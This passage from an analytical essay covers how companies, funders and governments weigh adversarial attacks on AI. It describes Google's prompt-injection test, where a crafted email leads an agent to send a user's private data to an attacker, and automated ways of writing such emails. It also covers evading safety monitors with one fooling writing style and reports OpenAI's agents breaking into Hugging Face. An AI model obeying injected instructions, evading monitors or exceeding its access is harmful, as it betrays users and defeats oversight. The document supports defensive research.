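Grosse and two of the same colleagues later asked a more factual question about what access outsiders have to companies' models and data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six types of attack in research papers, including evasion, poisoning and copying a model without permission.

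The survey found that all six attacks were possible in practice because at least some systems gave outsiders the necessary access, though this does not mean that anyone had carried them out. It also found that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than practitioners gave them. Only 4% of the practitioners gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. About 35% let outsiders submit inputs without giving them the model, which is enough for a black-box attack.

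The number of queries an outsider can submit also matters. The table compares practitioners' answers about this with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
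| No limit | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that few practitioners chose as their limit. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system that allows a million queries also allows 500. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against the systems in the three highest groups, which make up 24% of the sample, and one that needs only a handful would be possible against up to 44%. Grosse and colleagues therefore want researchers to study attacks that use fewer than 100 queries or get no feedback at all. They also point out that a company can easily add a limit where it has none, so today's settings may not last.

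The practitioners reported only the access they knew about. For example, a survey like this would have missed the spam-filter scores that Proofpoint accidentally put in its email headers until somebody noticed them.

### Has the low priority changed?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites this ranking and a statement from Microsoft's Security Response Center that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. That statement is hard to reconcile with the small number of known thefts, unless "incidents" includes flaws that researchers reported before criminals used them.

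It is much less clear whether ordinary companies have changed their priorities. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in 2026. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes practitioners' awareness as generally quite low, but bases this partly on the 2020 survey by Boenisch and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT.

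Recent researchers have at least been careful about how they ask. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), interviewers let staff who monitor companies for attacks name their own worries about language models before showing them a list of five risks. The order matters because people tend to agree that a risk is serious once they have heard it described, as the made-up attack showed. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), which included questions about adversarial AI, warns that people interested in AI were more likely to reply. A poll by a company that sells defences would have the same problems, and the company would also have a reason to find alarm.

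### Thirty per cent of what?

The best-known forecast in this field came from the market research firm Gartner, which predicted in October 2019 that through 2022, 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples against AI systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quoted the forecast as a reason for companies to act and added that Microsoft had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years.

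The forecast changed as people repeated it. Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, gave it as 30% of "all cyberattacks", a far larger claim because most cyberattacks don't involve a model. This version was wrong. In January 2023, just after the forecast's deadline, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described attacks on machine learning as "not common today".

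Gartner's own version of the forecast is harder to judge because an "AI cyberattack" could be an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses AI, and nobody had a count of either. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 3 of the 24 people who had experienced a circumvention described what was probably a deliberate attack on a model. That is 12.5%, far below Gartner's forecast. Excluding the nine vague answers and counting the two doubtful vehicle cases as attacks gives 5 out of 15, or 33%, which almost matches the forecast.

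In a Gartner survey, 41% of organisations said they had experienced an AI security incident, according to VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*. Insiders had compromised data in 60% of the incidents, and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. The 27% is close to the 30% figure, but attacks on AI infrastructure also include breaking into a server with a stolen password. SC Media, citing a Gartner report from October 2022, nevertheless described about one in four of the incidents as "adversarial attacks". It also repeated the 30% figure, but as a forecast for 2022 alone.

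### No entries among 145,000

In December 2020 the technology writer Ben Dickson looked for adversarial attacks in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of known software flaws. None of its more than 145,000 records mentioned adversarial attacks or adversarial examples. A search for "machine learning" found five flaws, mostly ordinary web bugs. Dickson also found nothing on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people who report flaws, or in GitHub's list of security advisories. The Next Web reprinted the resulting article as *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021).

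The database lists flaws in particular products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Adversarial examples don't fit such a list, because every image classifier has them and no patch removes them. The lack of entries therefore doesn't show neglect, as Dickson thought, or the absence of a threat, as a sceptic could have argued. In 2020 a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with the mismatch by publishing one general warning about misclassification attacks on machine-learning systems.

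The searches were also rough. Dickson found no research papers on adversarial examples from 2014, the year in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published theirs. One of the five machine-learning flaws let an attacker copy a model, which Dickson thought might enable adversarial attacks. It was probably the Proofpoint flaw, which researchers had used for that purpose. Microsoft dated the first database entry for a machine-learning component in a commercial product to 2020.

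The CVE database now has at least one entry for a prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711, as codingwithroby notes in *Prompt Injection Is the Input Bug of the Agent Era*. EchoLeak fits the CVE format because it affected one product and Microsoft could fix it.

Advisories for AI agents have also become common. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports on 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow tool n8n had 57 security advisories, Claude Code had 22, and the next three projects had 39 between them. These totals include every kind of security flaw, not just prompt injection, and a reported flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. They show that people now look for and report flaws in AI products, which Dickson had complained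 that hardly anyone did.

### What the forecasters missed

Sceptics seldom gave dates or numbers, so their record is harder to check. The analyst who considered adversarial machine learning futuristic was right, as far as anyone can tell, that criminals were not using gradient-based attacks. But less than three years after that interview, people were jailbreaking ChatGPT from their browsers. In 2022, half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues rated the chance of an attack on their own AI systems within 12 months as low or very low. Nothing suggests they were wrong about the systems they had at the time.

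Some narrower expectations also proved wrong. Konstantin Berlin doubted that criminals could easily automate varied malware, but about four years later a spy group largely did so. Carlini hoped that image classifiers would become steadily more robust, but the scores levelled off.

Around 2020, both the people warning about attacks and the sceptics were mostly discussing classifiers that companies already used. The first group expected criminals to take up the methods in research papers. The sceptics replied that criminals had easier methods, and they were mostly right. Hardly anyone on either side considered what would happen when companies sold products that follow instructions in plain language, because such products barely existed. Attacking these products took no knowledge of machine learning, so the sceptics' best argument no longer applied.

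Microsoft's expectation from January 2023 has held up better. The company thought attacks would probably become more common as businesses built machine learning into critical processes, and by 2026 outsiders had successfully attacked agents that could publish software or move money. The prediction gave no date, so it was hard to get wrong, but it did link attacks to what companies connect to their models. Forecasters could make such a prediction testable by estimating, for example, the chance that criminals steal at least $10 million through payment agents in the first year that a million people use them. Google could add similar numbers to its expectation that prompt injection will grow.

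## Spending and policy: how laboratories, funders and governments set priorities

Few of the institutions that pay for research on adversarial attacks publish forecasts, but their spending gives some idea of when they expect to need the results. This evidence is indirect, since a funder may back a subject because its staff know it well, and a company may advertise its defences because its customers are nervous. When funders give a reason at all, it is usually a harm they expect from future AI systems, rarely an attack that criminals already carry out. Companies that sell AI products focus more on the present, because people keep reporting flaws in their products.

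### Robustness as a route to AI safety

Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made at least eleven grants for robustness research in the early 2020s, totaling about $5.3 million, to ten researchers at eight universities. Most lasted three years. Cihang Xie's first grant dates from January 2021, and a renewal in January 2023 paid for two graduate students, according to *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* by Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Robin Jia's grant dates from August 2021, according to *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database of grants.

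| Researcher | University | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | California, Santa Cruz | $265,000, then $114,000 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
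| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | California, Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy usually described the research as "a means to improve AI safety", as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, without saying when it expected the harm to occur. Catherine Olsson, who argued in 2019 that the guacamole cat was a good research problem but a poor threat model, helped assess at least four of these grants, so Open Philanthropy probably understood that it was not paying to stop criminals.

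Some of the money went to people who were good at breaking defences. Madry and Brendel were among the four researchers who beat thirteen image defences in 2020, and Wagner had helped to attack nine other defences in 2018. Good testers were worth funding even though nobody found a fully robust classifier.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy later offered far more money for a somewhat different subject. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with applications closing on 15 April 2025. The call listed 21 research areas, starting with a group called "adversarial machine learning". Four of Open Philanthropy's eight favourite topics were in that group.

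Robustness had a higher place in the headings than before, but Open Philanthropy now worried mainly about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and wanted researchers to play the attacker to expose such behaviour. In its detailed guide, the *TAIS RFP*, Open Philanthropy said it was more interested in "safety", meaning violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them, than in "security", meaning violations that an adversary causes. It also preferred tests of rules that developers had trained into a model to tests of rules written in the prompt, which are typical of work on prompt injection.

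The guide also required applicants working on jailbreaks to look for cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, and to leave aside cases in which it gets confused or makes something up. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable, but it was not willing to wait for general progress to make models obey their rules.

Open Philanthropy also favoured research on alternatives to adversarial training, because it thought adversarial training generalised poorly in language models and made them less capable. One alternative, latent adversarial training, doesn't use hostile prompts. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces an answer. Researchers adjust these numbers until the model misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the adjustment. They don't have to find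 every jailbreak this way, but they have to choose the size of the adjustment. If it is too large, the model reaches states that no real prompt could produce, and if it is too small, the researchers miss states that an unusual prompt could produce.

Open Philanthropy also named circuit breaking as a promising line of research. Six months after applications closed, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks that got past the Circuit Breakers defence every time. This result counts against the method, but it somewhat supports the funder's view that the problem needed new ideas.

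Open Philanthropy acted in 2025 because it thought AI might be able to do most of the tasks of knowledge workers "in just a few years", and it wanted safety techniques to exist before the dangers appeared in use. It also wanted methods that would still work on AI far beyond human level, and accepted that basic research can take decades to become useful. It said its list of topics was biased towards areas its staff knew, and did not present the list as a ranking of the most important ones.

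Within a year of the deadline, somebody had hijacked Cline's coding agent with a prompt injection, the type of attack the guide gave less priority. Open Philanthropy's choice may still have been sound, because companies that sell agents lose customers when attackers hijack them and so already have a reason to pay for that research. A charity's money may add more in research from which no company expects to profit.

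Coefficient Giving has kept to future harms since then. In 2026 it invited people to start new AI safety organisations because "the world is not ready for transformative AI" (Coefficient Giving, *Project Tailwind*). It also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the Redwood grant at $36 million, nearly seven times the total for the eleven robustness grants. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, so money given mainly for future risks has already helped with a present incident.

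Other funders explain their timing less. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, with a deadline of 17 May 2026. The listing, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, describes research on understanding and controlling risks from frontier AI but gives no reason for the timing. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models. The company, which had recently released such models itself, wanted researchers to study, among other questions, whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills much more than its offensive ones. The answer would have been useful before the release, but a developer might have to wait years for it.

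### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many of these funders and researchers choose problems with a three-part test. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few people work on it, and tractable if more work would bring progress. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for a research training programme, lists such assessments among the work that trainees do for Coefficient's technical safety team. People often write the test as a product:

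> good per extra dollar = G × E × N

Here G (importance) is the good done by solving one more per cent of the problem, E (tractability) is the extra percentage solved when the resources for it grow by 1%, and N (neglectedness) is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises those resources. N is ten times as large for a field that receives $10 million as for one that receives $100 million. A crowded field can still be the best choice if its G or E is large enough to make up for its low N.

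Hendrycks and colleagues applied the test in 2021, giving each problem from one to three points on each part.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noticing unusual inputs or behaviour | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Using machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Clarifying which values an AI should follow | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Adversarial robustness scored poorly mostly because it was popular. It received one point for neglectedness, meaning it was among the ten most researched subjects at leading conferences, and two for tractability, meaning researchers could expect steady progress. The tractability rating was fair for image defences in 2021, but the scores for the best of those defences later levelled off, so it now looks generous for images. It may be about right for narrow filters on chatbots, which became much cheaper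 between 2025 and 2026.

The importance scale gives points only to problems whose solution would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so stopping all spam would probably earn none. Using these ratings therefore means ignoring most of the attacks that happen today, and a low rating for robustness is little help to a bank deciding whether to protect its assistant.

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks raised the importance rating of adversarial robustness from two points to three and left its other ratings unchanged. Their main reason was the problem with helper models that FAR.AI described a year later; no new attack had prompted the change. They were writing for people worried about human extinction, and thought that many readers of the earlier, academic paper would not have welcomed a full discussion of that risk.

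They gave two more reasons to fund the work early. General progress in AI had barely improved robustness, so waiting for better models would not help much. Robust training also usually made image classifiers less accurate, so research on it was unlikely to speed up the development of dangerous AI. The evidence on the first point is now more mixed, because longer reasoning has made some models better at ignoring injected instructions without any special training.

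They acknowledged the usual objections to studying small changes to pictures, but pointed out that a crowded field can still neglect some topics. Academics rarely studied large models because they lacked the computing power, and few people worked on attacks that the defender had not foreseen.

Timing affects all three factors. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Suppose a research field receives $50 million a year now and will receive $500 million a year in five years. An extra $1 million increases its budget by 2% today but by only 0.2% then. The test therefore favours spending before the money arrives, unless the early researchers are likely to pick the wrong problem. Stan also notes that outside scrutiny of AI companies would come to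 depend on the companies' share prices.

### Fifty-three experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security. An area was important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage, and tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average ratings, each out of five, to score each area's "promise". The score did not include neglectedness.

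The experts gave the highest score to research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, followed in order by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, tests for deception, oversight of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Adversarial robustness was not in the top five. The experts generally preferred testing what models can do and monitoring their behavior to theoretical work.

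The ranking is fragile. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and they rated only the areas they knew. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a five. If one of them had given it a four, the area would have dropped to third place. People also tend to think well of their own field, which may be why all but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

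The definition of tractability matters more for timing. It measures what $10 million will achieve in two years, so a defence that takes ten years to find cannot score well. Eight areas were rated important but not tractable, including access control and supply-chain security for AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for some of these. A funder who worked down the ranking would leave such slow problems until last, although the lead-time rule implies starting them first.

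### Can monitoring replace a robust model?

The case for spending more on robustness to prevent misuse is that models may soon give real help to someone building a biological weapon, people can still use prompts to get past the models' safeguards, and more money should bring faster progress on defences. This argument applies only to models that people can use solely through a company's service.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* accepts most of this but argues that the model itself may not have to be robust. Its plan against biological weapons starts by removing advanced biology from the main model's training data. People who need biology use a separate version, which costs perhaps five times as much and requires a passport. Several different monitoring programs score every question and answer, and experts read the most suspicious 1% or so. The company bans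 anyone they catch and reports them to the police.

The plan works because a would-be bioterrorist with little training probably needs hundreds of answers. If the monitors catch each dangerous question with probability c, and the attacker must ask k of them, the chance of catching the attacker in time is

> 1 − (1 − c)^k

A monitor that catches only 5% of dangerous questions (c = 5%) would be a very poor filter, but it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one question from someone who has to ask 100 of them (k = 100).

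If 200 groups tried, however, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. Redwood would respond by closing the service or strengthening the monitoring once more than three investigations were open. A bigger problem is that the formula treats the questions as independent. An attacker who finds a style of writing that fools all the monitors can use it for every question. If there is a 10% chance of finding such a style, the company catches the attacker only about 89% of the time, however many questions the attacker asks. Redwood hopes to prevent this by using varied monitors and banning people before they can experiment much. An attacker could still practise on a copy built from open models, and Redwood says a proper test of the plan should allow this.

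Robust monitors also make monitoring cheaper. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 200 messages, and a reviewer on $18 an hour needs 15 seconds for each. Reading every message would cost $15 per subscriber. Reading only the most suspicious 1% would cost 15 cents, but this works only if the monitors reliably rank dangerous messages near the top. The plan therefore still needs robustness research, though less of it.

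The number of harmful requests a company can tolerate is different for hacking, because thousands of people already hack for a living and AI mostly makes their work cheaper. Redwood estimates that a company could let through as many as 100,000 criminal requests and still keep the damage below $100 million. That estimate applied to models that were not far better than people at hacking. A model that can build a sophisticated exploit on its own does much more harm per request, so the tolerable number is probably much lower now.

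Redwood still thinks that, for most people, research on preventing misuse achieves less than research on preventing AI systems from taking control. It sees some overlap, because the same monitoring can also catch a model that is itself trying to cause harm. In 2025 Open Philanthropy backed both monitoring and work on improving the models themselves. Tests of monitoring were one of its favourite topics, but work on alternatives to adversarial training had to improve a single model without help from monitors, because monitors have flaws too. Backing both seems sensible when nobody knows which will work.

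### Governments: testing before anyone attacks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded this work for several years without waiting for an enemy to use adversarial attacks. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, supported theory and general defences against deception. The next programme, SABER, funds testing. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine known attacks to cause real harm in battle, and that "we certainly want to get in front of that issue". The March 2025 announcement gives the programme's length as 24 months but does not give a budget.

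DARPA's *SABER* openly addresses an expected harm. It reports that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational conditions, so the risk to military systems was largely unknown. Researchers had tested the attacks in simulations or in physical settings where they controlled far more than an enemy would. The program is meant to build a team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, using electronic and physical methods as well as adversarial examples where they help.

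The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence here than for spam. A spammer earns nothing from an unused attack, but an army may hide one until a war, in which case T would be the date of the war. DARPA therefore has a good reason to test early even if no one has ever attacked such a vehicle.

SABER may still be too late. It targets systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme will run until at least the middle of 2027, when some of those systems could already be in use. The exercises should produce useful results before then, but someone will still have to find and install defences against the weaknesses they reveal.

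Other government work costs less, and its value depends less on when attackers arrive. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives companies and researchers a common vocabulary. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fixable the way older database attacks are, and advised companies to limit what a hijacked system can do. The UK AI Security Institute had grants for systemic AI safety and a bounty for new ways of testing models. Open Philanthropy recommended both to people who didn't fit its own call for proposals.

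### A problem the laboratories do not expect to finish

Google and OpenAI treat prompt injection as a permanent risk of selling agents. Adam Gavish of Google's security team described it as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), which covers the company's email and document tools. OpenAI made much the same point in December 2025 about the agent in its Atlas browser, comparing prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate.

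Google's staff and automated programs attack its own products, outside researchers report flaws for a reward, and the security team watches social media and blogs for new attacks. The team reproduces and catalogues each attack, then uses a model to write many variations. It trains the defences on some of these and keeps others to test them. It then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each new defence.

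This should work well against known tricks and their close relatives. It is less clear how well it works against new ones, because variations on a catalogue may rely on only a few ideas, like the large sets of training attacks in the PIPETTE experiments. Gavish reports that training has made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much better.

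An earlier post, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, explains one of the tests. An AI agent's memory contains a made-up conversation in which the user mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address.

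Three programs try to write such an email. One uses a second model to suggest wordings and revises them based on how close the agent came to obeying. Another adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make success more likely. The third also rewrites the email in ordinary language, but uses only the agent's replies, not the probabilities behind them. Google then tests each email on many different conversations. The attacker doesn't know what the user has said, so the email has to extract whatever secret the conversation contains.

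The result is the share of attacks that succeed, and a laboratory test can't measure how many people will attack or what they can steal. The first two programs also have access to probabilities that an outsider usually would not. The test is therefore better for comparing two versions of Gemini than for predicting next year's thefts.

Google published its account of these defences in April 2026, the same month it reported finding few sophisticated injections on the web. The company evidently did not wait for large thefts before acting. It was responding partly to existing flaws that researchers had shown in its products and partly to attacks it expected to grow.

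### Limits that work without a robust model

Gavish lists three Google defences that don't require the model to recognise an attack. The product can ask the user to confirm an action, clean up web links, and restrict which tools an agent uses one after another. For example, a company might let an agent read a stranger's email or send files, but require permission to do both in the same task. Cleaning up links matters because an agent can leak a secret by putting it into a web address that the attacker controls.

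These limits have a short R because Google can change them centrally by editing settings, and can block a particular piece of text while its engineers are still preparing to retrain a model. They are also predictable, since a rule against sending files applies however persuasive the injection is. However, users have to approve more actions, and someone who sees twenty requests for confirmation a day may start to click "yes" without reading them.

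Bug bounties also make use of outsiders' time. Google pays researchers for new injections and invites some of them to attack features before release. Anthropic offered a reward for breaking its early classifiers. Bounties are good at finding weaknesses in a current product, but they pay for attacks, and the company still has to find the defence. They also attract people who would be satisfied with a few thousand dollars, so an attacker who could steal $175,000 from an agent's wallet would need some other reason to report the flaw.

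### Patching now or looking for a general defence

A patch starts to help as soon as a company installs it, and stops helping when attackers change tactics. Basic research helps nobody for years and may fail, but a general defence could make most of the patches unnecessary. Let p be the chance that the research succeeds, D the years it takes, H the number of years a company plans ahead, S the amount a general defence would save each year compared with patching, and k the yearly cost of the research. The research is worth paying for if

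> p × (H − D) × S > k × D

Suppose attacks would cost a company $10 million a year if it did nothing. Patches prevent 80% of these losses and cost $1 million a year. Research costs another $1 million a year for six years and has a 20% chance of producing a defence that prevents 95% of the losses and needs no patches. The defence would save $2.5 million a year more than patching does. Over ten years, the company could use it for only the last four, so the expected gain is $2 million. The research costs $6 million, so the company should keep patching and not fund the research.

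But if four such companies can all use the result, they gain $8 million between them, and the research is worth doing. None has a reason to pay for it alone. This is the usual argument for leaving basic research to governments and charities, and it applies strongly here because published defences are free to copy. A company that plans three years ahead also puts no value on a defence that takes six years to find, even if it is certain to work.

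Patching and research also compete for the same people. Someone who can invent a new attack can find this month's flaws or study why defences fail, and a company with a product on sale will usually pay more for finding flaws. But commercial pressure does not always favour patches. Anthropic's 2026 pause in releasing new frontier models gave it a large financial reason to improve its classifiers, though that incentive still favours defences that are ready in months over those that take ten years.

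Academics can plan further ahead, but they need publications. Popular problems have accepted tests, and a paper that raises the score is easy to write and judge. Woodside and Hendrycks found in 2022 that the most cited paper on noticing unusual inputs had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. This gives young researchers who want people to read their work a reason to join the larger field. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in a crowded field, somebody else may publish the same idea first.

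Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a popular problem with clear next steps can be a good place for a newcomer to learn. If everybody followed the advice to seek out neglected problems, those problems would soon be crowded. But the small-change game stayed popular long after it had disappointed its founders, which suggests that academics moved to other problems too slowly.

Funders can change what is easy to study. Computing credits, which both Open Philanthropy and Thinking Machines Lab offered, let academics test larger models than they could otherwise afford. A funder could also pay people to attack published defences, since other researchers benefit from learning that a defence fails. Open Philanthropy's grants to Madry, Brendel and Wagner came close to this, though that may not have been the intention.

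The table lists each institution's stated time horizon and what it funds. Charities have the longest horizons, and companies spend most of their money on systems that already exist.

| Institution | Horizon | What it pays for | Present or expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, early 2020s | Advanced AI, no date | University research on robustness, about $5.3 million | Expected |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | AI that could do most knowledge work within a few years, then superhuman AI | Research on 21 safety topics, about $40 million | Expected |
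| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Transformative AI, no date | New safety organisations, alongside $36 million for Redwood Research | Expected |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | None given | Projects of one to three years, some above $5 million | Risks from frontier AI, no reason about timing |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | None given | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant for work on open-weight models | No reason about timing |
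| DARPA, 2025 | Military systems that could be in use within one to three years | Realistic attacks on autonomous vehicles and aircraft, no published amount | Expected |
| Google, 2026 | Continuous, for products on sale and features close to release | Bounties, tests, patches, product limits and model training, no published amount | Present flaws and expected attacks |
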